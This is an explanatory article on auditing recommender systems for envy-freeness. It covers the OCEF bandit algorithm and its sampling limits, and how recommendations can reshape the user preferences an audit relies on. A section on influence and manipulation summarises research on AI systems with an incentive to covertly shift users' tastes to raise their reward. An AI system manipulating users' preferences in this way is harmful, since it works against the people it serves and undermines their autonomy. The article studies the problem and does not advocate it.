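# Envy-freeness audits of recommender systems that change their users' preferences

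## Recommender systems and the no-envy test

A recommender system is a program that chooses which items from a large catalogue to show each user. Recommenders fill the home pages of video and music services, order the posts on social networks, and suggest jobs, news articles and things to buy. One way to check whether a recommender treats its users fairly comes from the economics of fair division. The recommender passes if no user would rather have someone else's recommendations, a condition economists call no-envy or envy-freeness. An envy audit tests a running recommender for this condition by showing some users other users' recommendations. The published method for such audits takes each user's tastes as fixed. But recommendations can change what people like, so a system may pass because its users have come to like what they get.

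### How a recommender infers what people want

In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) describes the basic task in three steps. The system predicts how relevant each item is to a given user, ranks the items by that prediction, and shows the top of the list. It bases its predictions on the user's past behavior. Some of this evidence is explicit, such as a star rating or a like, and some is implicit, such as a click, a purchase, or the time spent watching a video. Implicit evidence is plentiful but ambiguous, since people also click on things they turn out to dislike.

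Each user has rated or clicked on only a small part of the catalogue, so the system has to predict how much they would like the rest. Collaborative filtering, one of the most common methods, assumes that people with similar records like similar things. One version, matrix factorisation, gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, called latent factors. It predicts how much a user will like an item by taking the inner product of their two lists (multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results). The length of the lists matters because, with a single number per user, the system can hardly distinguish one person's taste from another's.

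Two people on the same service can therefore see very different things, and sometimes the differences affect more than entertainment. In *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) cite a 2015 experiment in which women received fewer online ads for high-paying jobs than equally qualified men. But a difference in recommendations is weak evidence of unfairness by itself, because the two people may want different things. Do and colleagues propose no-envy as a way to distinguish unfair differences from those that reflect people's preferences.

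### The definition, with an example

Suppose the system has M users. For each user m it has a policy π^m, which fixes the probability of showing each item a in each context x (a search query, say, or the song that has just ended). The word "stream" will stand for the recommendations one user receives over time and, in formulas, for the policy that selects them. When user m sees item a in context x, the expected reward is ρ^m(a|x), a number between 0 and 1. The reward is whatever the auditor accepts as a sign of liking, such as a click or a good rating. The utility of any stream π for user m is then the average reward m would get from it:

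u^m(π) = Σ_x Σ_a q^m(x) π(a|x) ρ^m(a|x)

where q^m(x) is how often context x comes up for m. A recommender is envy-free up to a tolerance ε if, for all users m and n,

u^m(π^n) ≤ u^m(π^m) + ε.

The left side is what m would get from n's stream, and the right side is what m gets from their own, plus the tolerance. If the inequality fails, m envies n. "Envy" refers only to this comparison, so m need not be unhappy or even know about n. The economist William Thomson acknowledges in *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007) that a more neutral name would be more accurate, but he keeps "envy" only because everyone else uses it.

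Take two users of a music service, Ana and Ben, whose tastes stay fixed. There is one context and two kinds of song.

| Expected reward | Jazz | Pop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Ana's stream is 70% jazz and 30% pop, and Ben's is the reverse. Ana gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 from her own stream and would get 0.45 from Ben's. Ben gets 0.75 from his own and would get 0.55 from Ana's, so neither envies the other.

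Suppose the system wrongly classifies Ana as a pop fan and sends her 10% jazz and 90% pop. Her utility drops to 0.35, while Ben's stream would still give her 0.45, so she envies him by 0.10. Ben also envies Ana, because her new stream would give him 0.85 instead of 0.75. Both would gain by swapping streams. The system fails the no-envy test at ε = 0.05, the tolerance Do and colleagues use in their experiments.

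Do and colleagues list several possible causes of this kind of envy: models too simple to capture unusual tastes, sponsored items that go to the wrong people, and background data that the service has collected more thoroughly for some users than for others. In every case, the system already produces a stream that would be better for the envious user but gives it to somebody else.

### Where the test comes from

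The economist Duncan Foley proposed the test in 1967 for the division of goods. Each person imagines changing places with every other; "If no one is willing to change, the allocation is equitable", as Velez (2016), in *Fairness and externalities*, quotes him. Foley wanted the comparison to run over whole lifetimes of consumption, so that a spendthrift would have no complaint against the later comforts of the thrifty. (The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had published much the same idea earlier and traced it to conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, but Foley made it known.)

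Hal Varian took up the test in *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (1974), where he called an allocation fair if it is both envy-free and efficient, meaning that no other division would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. The efficiency condition is needed because envy-freeness alone is easy to achieve. If every good is divided equally, nobody can envy anybody, even if half the people can't use what they got. If people then trade their equal shares at common prices, the outcome is efficient. It is also envy-free, because everyone has the same budget and could have bought any other person's bundle. According to *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory* (Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia, 2025), Varian still regarded his definition as a minimal requirement, because it depends only on people's preferences and the total stock of goods, and not on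 who worked for the goods or needs them most. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin later built an ideal of equality of resources on the same test.

Machine learning researchers adopted the no-envy test because they were dissatisfied with parity, the rule that different social groups should get equal treatment or equal outcomes. In *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) replaced parity with the condition that each group should collectively prefer its own treatment, or its own outcomes, to those of any other group. This condition allowed more accurate classifiers than parity did. Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues applied the comparison to individuals instead of groups in *Envy-Free Classification* (2018).

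Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, welcomed the no-envy test but thought it too strict for some decisions. They imagine a university allocating job interviews to three equally qualified students, each with a different favourite employer. A rule that similar people must get similar outcomes forbids giving each student their favourite, which seems absurd, while the no-envy test allows it. A fourth student has much lower grades and the same favourite as the first. If the fourth gets no interview, they will envy the first, yet few people would call the result unfair. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition, under which one person's envy of another counts for less the more their qualifications differ. The objection has force for job advertisements but very little for songs and films, which nobody has to qualify for.

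Recommending differs from dividing goods in two further ways, which Do and colleagues point out: the same item can go to any number of users, and the system does not know what people truly prefer. The first difference makes no-envy much easier to achieve, and the second makes it harder to check. (Some platforms do have something scarce to hand out. On dating and job sites the users are themselves the items, and Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, apply no-envy to the chance of appearing high on other people's lists.)

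### Equal recommendations and equal satisfaction

Audits of fairness to users had mostly relied on two other standards. Recommendation parity requires that everyone (or every group) get the same distribution of items. Equal user utility requires that everyone be equally satisfied, meaning u^m(π^m) = u^n(π^n) for all m and n. The first arrangement for Ana and Ben satisfies no-envy but violates both of these standards, because their streams differ and so do their utilities (0.65 and 0.75).

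Parity would leave both of them worse off. On a shared stream of half jazz and half pop, Ana gets 0.55 and Ben 0.65, whereas all jazz would give her 0.8 and all pop would give him 0.9. Requiring equal utility can create envy where there was none. If both start with their best streams, Ana cannot go above 0.8, so equalising their utilities means lowering Ben's to 0.8, for instance by mixing 20% jazz into his pop. Ana gains nothing from this. Suppose a third user, Cal, gets 0.8 from pop and 0.2 from jazz. Cal is already at the common level and keeps an all-pop stream, which Ben would now prefer to his own by 0.10.

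Do and colleagues found the same effect in a large simulation that estimated users' tastes from real listening records on the music site Last.fm. When they added a heavy penalty for unequal utility, total utility fell from 1726 to 1552, and 61% of users envied someone by more than 0.05. With film ratings from MovieLens, total utility fell less, from 1761 to 1671, and 13% of users were envious. Without the penalty, no user envied another in either case.

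Giving each user their best stream is envy-free for any set of users. Let π^{m,*} be the stream that maximises u^m. User m could have been given n's best stream, so u^m(π^{n,*}) ≤ u^m(π^{m,*}), and m does not envy n. A company that serves its users as well as it can therefore meets the standard, which is a large part of the standard's appeal.

The no-envy test also avoids an old difficulty in economics, that of comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. An auditor checking for equal satisfaction has to compare Ana's 0.65 with Ben's 0.75. Ben's score may be higher because he is better served or just because he presses the like button more freely, and the auditor can't tell which from the scores alone. The no-envy inequality uses the same function u^m on both sides, so it always compares two streams for one person. If Ben's rewards were all half as large because he gave likes sparingly,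 his ranking of the streams would not change.

Strictly, this holds only when ε is zero. The tolerance is an amount of reward, and halving a user's recorded rewards also halves their measured envy. Ana's envy of 0.10 would fall to 0.05, which is within the tolerance of 0.05. Using the same tolerance for everyone therefore requires a little of the comparison between people that the test was meant to avoid, though much less than equal utility does.

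### What the test leaves out even when tastes are fixed

If every user gets their best stream, nobody envies anyone, but a system can be envy-free without giving users their best streams. In the first arrangement, Ana gets 0.65 when she could have 0.8, and the system still passes because an audit compares her stream only with those other users receive, none of which is a purer stream of jazz. Do and colleagues show that an envy-free system must be close to optimal if its users' streams, taken together, come close to covering every stream that could be best for somebody. This condition is hard to meet, because even ten items and six contexts give a million such streams (one choice of item for each context), and real catalogues are vastly larger. The number of possible streams is also why an auditor can hope to check for envy but not for optimality.

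A recommender system can pass the no-envy test either because it predicts its users' preferences very well or because it doesn't personalise at all. If everyone gets the same recommendations, there is nothing to envy, however bad they are. In simulations by Do and colleagues, a recommender with one latent factor amounted to a list of the most popular items, the same for everyone, and produced no envy. Envy appeared when they allowed more factors and the system began to personalise, though poorly. It declined again as the number of factors grew and the predictions improved.

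Personalised streams can be just as worthless and still pass. Kim and colleagues construct a case with two groups of people, S and T, of equal size, and three possible outcomes, p, q and r. Everyone wants p and gets nothing from the other two. The decision-maker has interests of its own:

| Outcome | Value to each person | Value to the decision-maker, person in S | Value to the decision-maker, person in T |
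| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | 1 | slightly over ½ | slightly over ½ |
| q | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the decision-maker has to treat everyone alike, it gives everyone p, because p returns a little more than the average of ½ per person it would get from either q or r. Everyone then has a utility of 1. If the rule requires only no-envy, the decision-maker gives q to everyone in S and r to everyone in T, which nearly doubles its return. Everyone's utility falls to zero, but nobody envies anybody, because the other group's outcome would also give them zero utility.

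This example could describe advertising, with p as something useful and q and r as two sponsored feeds, each aimed at the people who bring in the most money. Kim and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because they want to separate preventing discrimination from promoting welfare, and they note that a decision-maker can add a minimum level of welfare as a constraint. That seems a fair reply for a test of discrimination, but it means that a system can pass whether or not its recommendations are good.

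### When the recommender has changed the judge

All of this assumes that the recommender discovers ρ^m, the table of what user m likes, but does not affect it. Do and colleagues explicitly assume that rewards, contexts and streams stay fixed during the audit. They consider this reasonable when significant changes take weeks, and they leave changing conditions for future work. But even if users' tastes stay fixed during an audit, they may have changed a lot in the years before it.

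In the earlier example, Ana's stream is 90% pop. An audit in her first week would find that she envies Ben. If the system changes nothing and she slowly comes to prefer pop, a later audit will find that she doesn't. The system can therefore remove her envy either by changing the stream to suit her or by leaving it alone until she comes to like it. Both audits test the same inequality, and only the preferences used to compare the two streams differ. If the recommender has changed Ana's preferences, which ones should the audit use? It could use the ones she had when she signed up, the ones she has now, the ones she would have had without the service, or the ones she would stand by if she knew how they had come about.

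## How an envy audit is carried out

A company checking its recommender for envy might start with its own logs, which record what it showed Ana and Ben and how each of them reacted. But the no-envy inequality also includes u^m(π^n), the utility Ana would get from Ben's stream, which she has never received. If Ben gets a kind of music that the system has never played to Ana, the logs contain no evidence of how she would react to it.

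### Why logs are not enough

Researchers estimate envy from logs. Some use the recommender's own predictions of what each user likes, but these often differ from people's true preferences (*A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems*, 2022). An error in the predictions can therefore both cause envy and hide it from the audit. For example, if a system wrongly takes Ana for a pop fan, it sends her too much pop. It also predicts that she wouldn't want Ben's stream, which has more jazz, so an audit based on that prediction misses her envy.

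Other audits hide part of each user's record and count how many of the hidden items appear in each list of recommendations. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, did this with seven recommenders on four datasets. On data from a video service, between 39% and 91% of users were envious by more than 0.05, depending on the recommender. These figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. The hidden items can only be ones the user came across, so a recommended video that the user would have loved but never saw counts as a miss. The score is also the share of hits in a list of ten, so it moves in steps of 0.1, and one extra hit in any of about 3,500 other lists is enough to count a user as envious.

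Even simple averages from a service's logs can be misleading. The average reaction to a category of video can change when nothing about the category has changed, because the recommender determines who sees each video. *When Category Means Move* (2026) compares each category's average in a service's ordinary logs with its average for videos that the service inserted at random.

### Swapping recommendations

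Do and colleagues therefore propose an experiment on the running service. Each time a user is due a recommendation, the auditor either shows the normal one or replaces it with one the system would have given another user in the same context. If Ana has just finished a song, the auditor looks up what the system would play Ben after that song, plays that to Ana, and records her reaction. In AIhub's *Interview with Virginie Do* (2022), Do gives likes, shares and ratings as examples of reactions an auditor could use.

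An envy audit takes more access than most fairness audits, which outsiders can often carry out by comparing what different people see. The auditor must be able to query one user's policy and send the result to another. Nobody has to build a new recommender, though, because envy depends only on streams the system already produces. Do and colleagues add that the auditor must meet the ethical standards for randomised experiments and make sure the swaps don't violate anyone's privacy, since Ben's recommendations may reveal something about him. They then assume that both conditions are met.

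The auditor now faces a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler has several machines with unknown average payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Here each stream is a machine, or "arm". Ana's own stream is arm 0, the baseline, with average reward μ_0. The streams of K other users are arms 1 to K, with average rewards μ_1 to μ_K. All rewards are measured by Ana's reactions. The auditor only needs to know whether any arm beats the baseline, whereas most work on bandits looks for the best arm or tries to win as much as possible along the way. But the baseline's average is also unknown, and Ana should not have to listen to weeks of bad music while the auditor finds out.

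### The OCEF algorithm

The algorithm that Do and colleagues designed for this is OCEF, short for Online Certification of Envy-Freeness. It keeps a confidence interval for each stream, which is a range around the average reward so far that very probably contains the true average. In nearly the form they use, the range extends on either side of the observed average by

β = √(4 ln(c ln 2N) / N)

where N is the number of times the auditor has used that stream, and c is a constant that grows with the number of streams and with the confidence required. These intervals are wider than textbook ones. In return, they hold at every step at once, so the auditor can look at the results after every recommendation and stop as soon as the answer is clear.

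At the start, all K comparison streams are in play. Each round then goes as follows:

1. OCEF picks one of the comparison streams still in play, for instance at random.
2. It shows Ana a recommendation from that stream. It uses her own stream instead if the baseline's interval is wider than that of some stream in play, or if a swap might cost her too much.
3. It records her reaction and updates the intervals.
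4. It drops any comparison stream whose upper limit is no higher than the baseline's lower limit plus ε.
5. If the lower limit of some comparison stream is above the baseline's upper limit, OCEF stops and returns "envy". If no comparison streams are left, it stops and returns "no envy". Otherwise it starts another round.

Step 2 limits how far the audit can lower the average quality of everything Ana has received since it began. At every point, that average must be at least 1 − α times the baseline, where the auditor chooses α. If α is 0.05 and Ana's own stream gives her an average of 0.35, her average must stay at or above 0.3325, so the auditor can use a stream that averages only 0.10 for at most 7% of her recommendations. Because the true averages are unknown, OCEF uses a low estimate of what the swapped recommendations have given her and a high estimate of what her own stream would have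 given. Early in an audit, when the intervals are wide, it therefore shows her mostly her own stream.

In the earlier example, the wrongly classified Ana gets 0.35 from her own stream and would get 0.45 from Ben's. With Ben's as the only comparison stream and δ = 0.05 (a 5% chance of error), c is about 63. OCEF returns "envy" once the two intervals separate, which happens when each extends about 0.05 from its centre. By the formula, this takes roughly 10,000 recommendations from each stream. A conventional test with a sample size fixed in advance would need only about 500 from each to detect the same difference nine times in ten. Much of the audit's length therefore comes from its conservative intervals.

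### Two verdicts that overlap

Theorem 1, the main theoretical result of Do and colleagues, covers the audit of one user. With probability at least 1 − δ, OCEF returns a correct verdict, satisfies the cost constraint throughout, and keeps both its duration and the user's total loss of reward within stated limits.

Those limits depend on how close the comparisons are. For each comparison stream k, let η_k be the larger of μ_k − μ_0 and μ_0 + ε − μ_k. If the constraint on lost reward is loose, the time needed to settle that comparison grows roughly as 1/η_k², so halving η_k quadruples it. If the constraint is strict, the time grows roughly as 1/(αμ_0η_k), because the auditor has to show the user's own stream so often. The lost reward grows only as 1/η_k, because each swap to a stream almost as good as the user's own loses the user little reward.

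A verdict of "envy" is correct if any comparison stream is even slightly better for the user than their own, and a verdict of "no envy" is correct if none is better by more than ε. If ε = 0.05 and the best comparison stream is better by 0.03, both verdicts are correct, and OCEF may return either.

Do and colleagues need this overlap to guarantee that the audit ends. If "envy" also required a difference of more than ε, the audit might never stop for a stream better by exactly ε, because the evidence would stay close to the dividing line. With the overlap, every stream is at least ε/2 away from one of the two boundaries (η_k is never smaller than that), so even the worst case takes a finite time. However, a finding of envy doesn't show that the tolerance has been exceeded. To report a violation of the ε standard, an auditor would have to keep collecting data until the lower limit for the other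 stream was more than ε above the upper limit for the user's own.

### From one user to the whole system

An exact audit would run OCEF for every user against every other user's stream. For 2,000 users that is almost four million comparisons, and the total grows with the square of the number of users. Do and colleagues therefore relax the standard with two small numbers, γ and λ. A user counts as envious only if they would prefer the streams of more than a fraction γ of all users to their own, each by more than ε. The system passes if at most a fraction λ of its users are envious.

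Their AUDIT procedure tests this by sampling. It draws M̃ users at random, draws K comparison streams for each of them, and runs OCEF on all M̃ users in parallel. As soon as OCEF finds envy in any of them, AUDIT stops and declares the system not envy-free. If OCEF clears them all, AUDIT certifies the system. The sample sizes are

M̃ = ⌈ln(3/δ) / λ⌉ and K = ⌈ln(3M̃/δ) / ln(1/(1 − γ))⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For ε = δ = 0.05 and λ = γ = 0.1, the first formula gives ln(60)/0.1 = 40.9, so 41 users. The second gives ln(2460)/ln(1/0.9) = 7.81/0.105 = 74.1, so 75 streams for each user.

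A sample of 41 users, with 75 random streams for each, is enough. If more than 10% of users were envious, the chance of missing all of them in a random sample of 41 would be below 0.9^41, or 1.3%. If a user preferred more than 10% of all streams to their own, the chance that 75 random streams included none of those would be below 0.9^75, or 0.04%. The rest of the 5% error is allowed for mistakes by OCEF itself. Neither sample size depends on the number of users, so an audit of a hundred million people needs the same 3,075 comparisons as an audit of 2,000.

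A service of that size, however, can be certified and still have ten million envious users. The certificate also gives little protection to people with rare tastes, who are the most likely to suffer when a model is too simple. Suppose that 1% of users love jazz and get pop, while another 1% get the jazz streams that the first group would prefer. This system meets the relaxed standard, even if the envy is severe, because the better streams make up less than 10% of the total. AUDIT may still find the problem, but it has to draw both a neglected jazz lover and a jazz stream, and the chance of that is about one in five.

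### The experiments

Do and colleagues tested this in simulation. For music, they used the listening histories of about 1,900 Last.fm users and the 2,500 items those users played most. For films, they used the 2,000 users and 2,500 films with the most ratings in a MovieLens dataset. Each user had played or rated only some of the items, so they filled in the rest with matrix factorisation and treated the completed table as the users' true tastes. They then hid 30% of the table from a simulated recommender, which predicted the missing entries. A simulated user liked a recommended item with the probability given in the complete table.

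Because the true tastes were known, envy could be calculated directly. It rose and then fell as the number of latent factors in the recommender increased from 1 to 256. Adding a penalty for unequal utility also created envy, raising the average from zero to 0.10 on Last.fm and 0.04 on MovieLens.

For the audit, the recommender had 48 latent factors and chose items at random, favouring those with higher predicted scores. A setting called the inverse temperature controls how strongly it favours them. At 5, users' streams were fairly similar and the system was envy-free. At a higher setting (10 in the paper's main text, 15 in its appendix), the streams differed more and some users were envious. The same model made the predictions in both cases, so favouring high-scoring items more strongly was enough to make its errors cause envy.

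AUDIT was run with 41 users and 75 streams each. In the envy-free systems, the audit reduced users' reward, and the reduction grew as the constraint was loosened by raising α. In the systems with envy, the audit increased users' reward, because many of the swapped recommendations were better than what the envious users normally got.

On MovieLens, and in three of four smaller tests with ten arms, the audit was shortest at an intermediate α. A moderately strict constraint makes the auditor show people their own stream more often, which makes the estimate of the baseline used in every comparison more precise. A very strict constraint lengthens the audit because the auditor learns too little about the other streams.

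These results are good evidence that the algorithm does what its designers proved it would, but weaker evidence about real audiences. A matrix factorisation model generated the "true tastes", so they are probably tidier than real ones, and no simulated listener came to like a song by hearing it often.

### The assumption that nothing changes

OCEF averages all the rewards a user has given since the audit began, which makes sense only if those rewards all reflect the same tastes. Do and colleagues therefore have to assume that tastes, contexts and policies all stay fixed (stationarity). They defend this assumption on the grounds that significant changes may take weeks, but that argument holds only if the audit finishes sooner.

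Whether an audit is that quick depends on how many recommendations people receive. With 75 streams per user and the stricter confidence level that AUDIT requires, c rises to about 26,600. If a comparison stream is worse than the user's own by 0.3, a large difference on a scale from 0 to 1, an auditor who already knew the baseline exactly would still need about 400 recommendations from that stream to rule it out. Ruling out 75 such streams would take 30,000 recommendations, or 300 days at a hundred a day. A stream exactly as good as the user's own would take about 20,000 recommendations by itself. Someone who watches a thousand short videos a day might get through the 30,000 in a month, but for songs or films the defence looks doubtful unless the auditor accepts a larger tolerance or finds narrower intervals.

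Pooling users with nearly the same tastes and streams would also help, and Do and colleagues describe a version of the audit for such groups. A hundred members could share the 30,000 recommendations and finish in three days. But the guarantee weakens as members differ more. If their tastes and streams each differ by up to ε̃, finding that no group envies another by more than ε guarantees only that no individual envies another by more than ε + 4ε̃.

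The audit may also change the policies. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a large short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks afterward. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender, which had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted and changed their feeds after training on their reactions to the clips. An envy audit also shows people things that the recommender would have withheld, so it may alter the streams it compares unless the company freezes the policies and keeps the audit's data out of training. The company can't keep listeners'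 tastes fixed, though, and hearing 10,000 of Ben's songs might well affect Ana's.

All of these problems arise during an audit, but preferences can also change before one begins, and the defence offered by Do and colleagues does not apply to changes that were already complete. If Ana has already come to prefer pop and her tastes have been steady since, every assumption of Theorem 1 holds, and a verdict of "no envy" will be correct for the tastes she has when the audit starts. Slow change makes it safer to assume that preferences stay constant during an audit, but it also makes earlier changes easy to miss. If her liking for a genre rises by 0.01 a month, a two-week audit can ignore the change, but over three years it adds up to 0.36.

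### Later methods

Do and colleagues still assumed stationarity in a short version of the paper published in 2023. Do had told AIhub in 2022 that the next step was to allow for complex changes in user behaviour "over the course of the audit". That would account for changes that happen while the auditor is collecting data, but not for earlier ones.

Methods for handling that kind of drift exist for other standards of fairness. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) presents tests that an auditor can run continuously while the model or the population changes, but they compare social groups and don't measure individual preferences. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) models a user's interactions with a recommender step by step, with each recommendation depending on earlier interactions. One of the things it measures is how far a user could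 have changed their recommendations by behaving differently. An envy audit for changing tastes would have to measure the reverse, how different recommendations would have changed the user.

Most work on envy itself addresses other problems. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) studies envy that arises because a system experiments on its users. In its simplest example, two people visit every day, one after the other, and the system has two options whose quality varies from day to day. The system tries one option on the first visitor and repeats it for the second only if it turned out well. The first visitor gets 1/2 on average and the second 5/8, so anyone who tends to arrive early falls steadily behind. All users in this model have the same fixed tastes. *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods via Noisy Queries* (2026), like OCEF, also deals with learning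 preferences from unreliable answers, but its purpose is to divide a set of goods between two people rather than to test a running system.

Aird, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Envy-Free but Still Unfair*, would rather give up envy-freeness as a standard. In one of their examples, 99 users who like only blue items each get two blue items and three red ones, while a single user who likes only red gets two red and three blue. Everyone has a utility of 2, which Aird and colleagues consider perfectly fair, yet everyone is envious because the other kind of stream would give them 3. An audit would be right to fail this system. The same items can be recommended to any number of users, so the system could give each user the stream they prefer.

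As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an envy audit for users whose tastes change. Rampisela and colleagues found three envy measures in their review of the field, and all three use a single fixed record of what each user likes.

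## How recommendations change what people want

An envy audit can rely on a fixed record of each user's tastes only if recommendations don't change those tastes. This is hard to test because most experiments measure what people do, believe or feel, and a recommender can change any of these without changing what people like.

### What counts as a change of preference

In the no-envy test, Ana's preferences are the numbers ρ(a|x), her average reward from song a in context x. Let h stand for all the recommendations she has received so far, and write the reward as ρ(a|x, h). Her recommendations have shifted her preferences if some other history h′ would have left her with different numbers:

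ρ(a|x, h) ≠ ρ(a|x, h′) for some a and x.

Researchers could test whether recommendations change people's tastes by giving randomly chosen groups different streams for a while, then playing everyone the same songs and comparing their reactions. The songs have to be the same at the end because people whose tastes haven't changed will still behave differently when they have different things to choose from.

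In *WatchLens* (2026), thirty university students watched short videos for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. They watched for longer when the list next to each video offered more of the same category than when it drew equally on five categories. This change in behavior could happen even if everyone's tastes stayed the same, since somebody who has just chosen a cooking video probably feels like watching cooking videos. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports a much larger experiment on Netflix, with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles of one kind, such as series instead of films. This shows how prominence affects what people choose, but doesn't show whether it changes what they like.

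New beliefs can also change people's behavior without changing their preferences. Someone who learns that a film lasts four hours may skip it tonight but still like long films as much as before. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which one way of ranking posts made people's factual judgments more accurate. Moods pass more quickly than beliefs or preferences, and an auditor who records Ana's reactions on a bad day may mistake her mood for a preference.

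Sometimes people watch different things only because the recommender has changed. In the bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied, the platform learned from people's reactions that it had been showing some of them too few celebrity videos. It had little chance to learn this from its ordinary records, because users who rarely see a kind of video rarely react to it. Luo and colleagues think these users liked celebrity videos all along, though in a company's logs the extra viewing that followed would look just like a growing taste for celebrities.

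### Influence and manipulation

Preferences also shift for reasons unrelated to a recommender. Ana may come to like pop because her new friends do. If her recommendations caused the shift instead, the recommender has influenced her. Saying that it manipulated her is a stronger claim. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

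A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues look for this incentive by diagramming causes and effects. It exists if a path runs from the system's actions, through the user's preferences, to the system's reward. The system may still not act on the incentive, perhaps because it had too little data or training. A system has intent, in their sense, if its behavior reflects something like planning toward an objective rather than chance. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that its designers remain responsible. One possible test of intent is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence.

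Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call the influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if they know about it but don't agree. Recommenders may be covert almost by default, since few users understand how their feeds work.

Harm is the hardest of the four to define, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If the comparison is with the person's initial state, every change counts as harm, even when a reader becomes better informed. A more promising comparison is with how the person would have changed anyway, which Micah Carroll and colleagues tried to estimate in a 2022 simulation. But somebody then has to decide whether the alternative is a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's service, or no service at all.

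Carroll and colleagues object to some researchers' proposal to count all intentional influence as manipulation, though they don't settle on one definition of their own. A program that chooses the order of math exercises, for example, is supposed to change what students believe and would be useless otherwise.

If Ana has come to prefer pop to jazz because of what the system played her, the preferences that an envy audit uses have changed. An auditor can recognize this without settling most questions about the system's incentive or intent, or about whether the change was covert or harmful. Those questions matter when deciding whether her new preferences deserve as much weight as her old ones.

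### A model of self-reinforcing taste

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give a simple model of how recommendations could shift tastes. As in matrix factorisation, the inner product of a user's list of numbers and an item's list gives the user's affinity for the item. Dean and Morgenstern scale every list to length 1. Each list is then an arrow of fixed length, and affinity runs from −1 (complete dislike) to 1 (a perfect match). When a user with preferences p_t receives item q_t, the preferences change in two steps:

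p̃_{t+1} = p_t + η (p_t · q_t) q_t

p_{t+1} = p̃_{t+1} / ‖p̃_{t+1}‖

The second step only restores the length to 1. The number η, the step size, determines how impressionable the user is.

The term added in the first step is the item's arrow multiplied by the user's affinity for it. If the user likes the item, the affinity is positive and their preferences turn toward it, which makes them like it more the next time. If they dislike it, the affinity is negative and their preferences turn away. An item has no effect if the user is completely indifferent to it. The rule comes from research on opinions, where it represents biased assimilation, people's tendency to move closer to views they already lean toward and further from views they reject.

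Suppose the system recommends the same item q every time. Each recommendation multiplies the part of p that points along q by 1 + η and leaves the rest unchanged, so the arrow keeps turning toward q. Proposition 1 describes the path. For a constant step size,

1/(p_t · q)² = 1 + (1 + η)^(−2t) × [1/(p_0 · q)² − 1].

(The printed proposition has −t in the exponent, but the proof gives −2t.) The last term shrinks exponentially, so the affinity approaches 1 for any item the user initially liked, even slightly, and −1 for any item they initially disliked.

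Take a listener with an affinity of 0.98 for jazz and 0.20 for pop, treat jazz and pop as arrows at right angles, and set η to 0.1. If the system plays nothing but pop, the formula gives:

| Pop songs heard | Affinity for pop | Affinity for jazz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.27 |

Pop overtakes jazz at the seventeenth song. The listener's liking for jazz falls even though they have heard none, because with arrows of fixed length one taste can grow only if another shrinks. The fixed length is an assumption of the model, and plenty of people seem to acquire new tastes and keep the old ones. The step size of 0.1 is also arbitrary, and a smaller one would produce the same path more slowly. Dean and Morgenstern also consider users who become less impressionable over time, and those users' preferences still end up at q.

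In this model, keeping users satisfied becomes "almost trivial". Dean and Morgenstern measure a recommender's failure by its regret, the sum over all recommendations of 1 minus the user's affinity. For the listener above, total regret is about 12 whether the system plays a hundred pop songs or a hundred thousand, because almost all of it builds up before the listener adapts. Proposition 3 shows more generally that the regret from repeating any item the user initially liked, however slightly, never exceeds a fixed limit. The limit is lower for items the user liked more, so good predictions still help a little. A system that doesn't know what the user likes can try one of two contrasting items for a while, then keep it or switch to the other depending on the user's reactions. Its regret then grows only logarithmically with the number of recommendations.

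If people are anything like this, a high satisfaction score is poor evidence that the recommendations matched what a user already wanted. The system could have picked something mediocre and repeated it until the user liked it.

Users in the model also become more alike. If a service gives each person the item closest to their tastes, everyone who started near the same item ends up with tastes that match it exactly. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". It differs from polarization, in which a whole population moves to two opposite poles, because there can be as many end points as there are items.

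Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider a different goal for recommenders, which is to keep the user's preferences, p_t, close to their initial preferences, p_0. A random mixture of items can do this better than repeating the item closest to p_0, because the user drifts toward a repeated item unless it matches p_0 exactly. If a listener's tastes lie between jazz and pop, each jazz song pulls them one way and each pop song the other, and the right proportions balance the pulls. They show how to calculate those proportions. The method needs a catalogue with suitable items on each side of the user's tastes. It also needs users who become less impressionable with time, because otherwise each new song keeps shifting their preferences.

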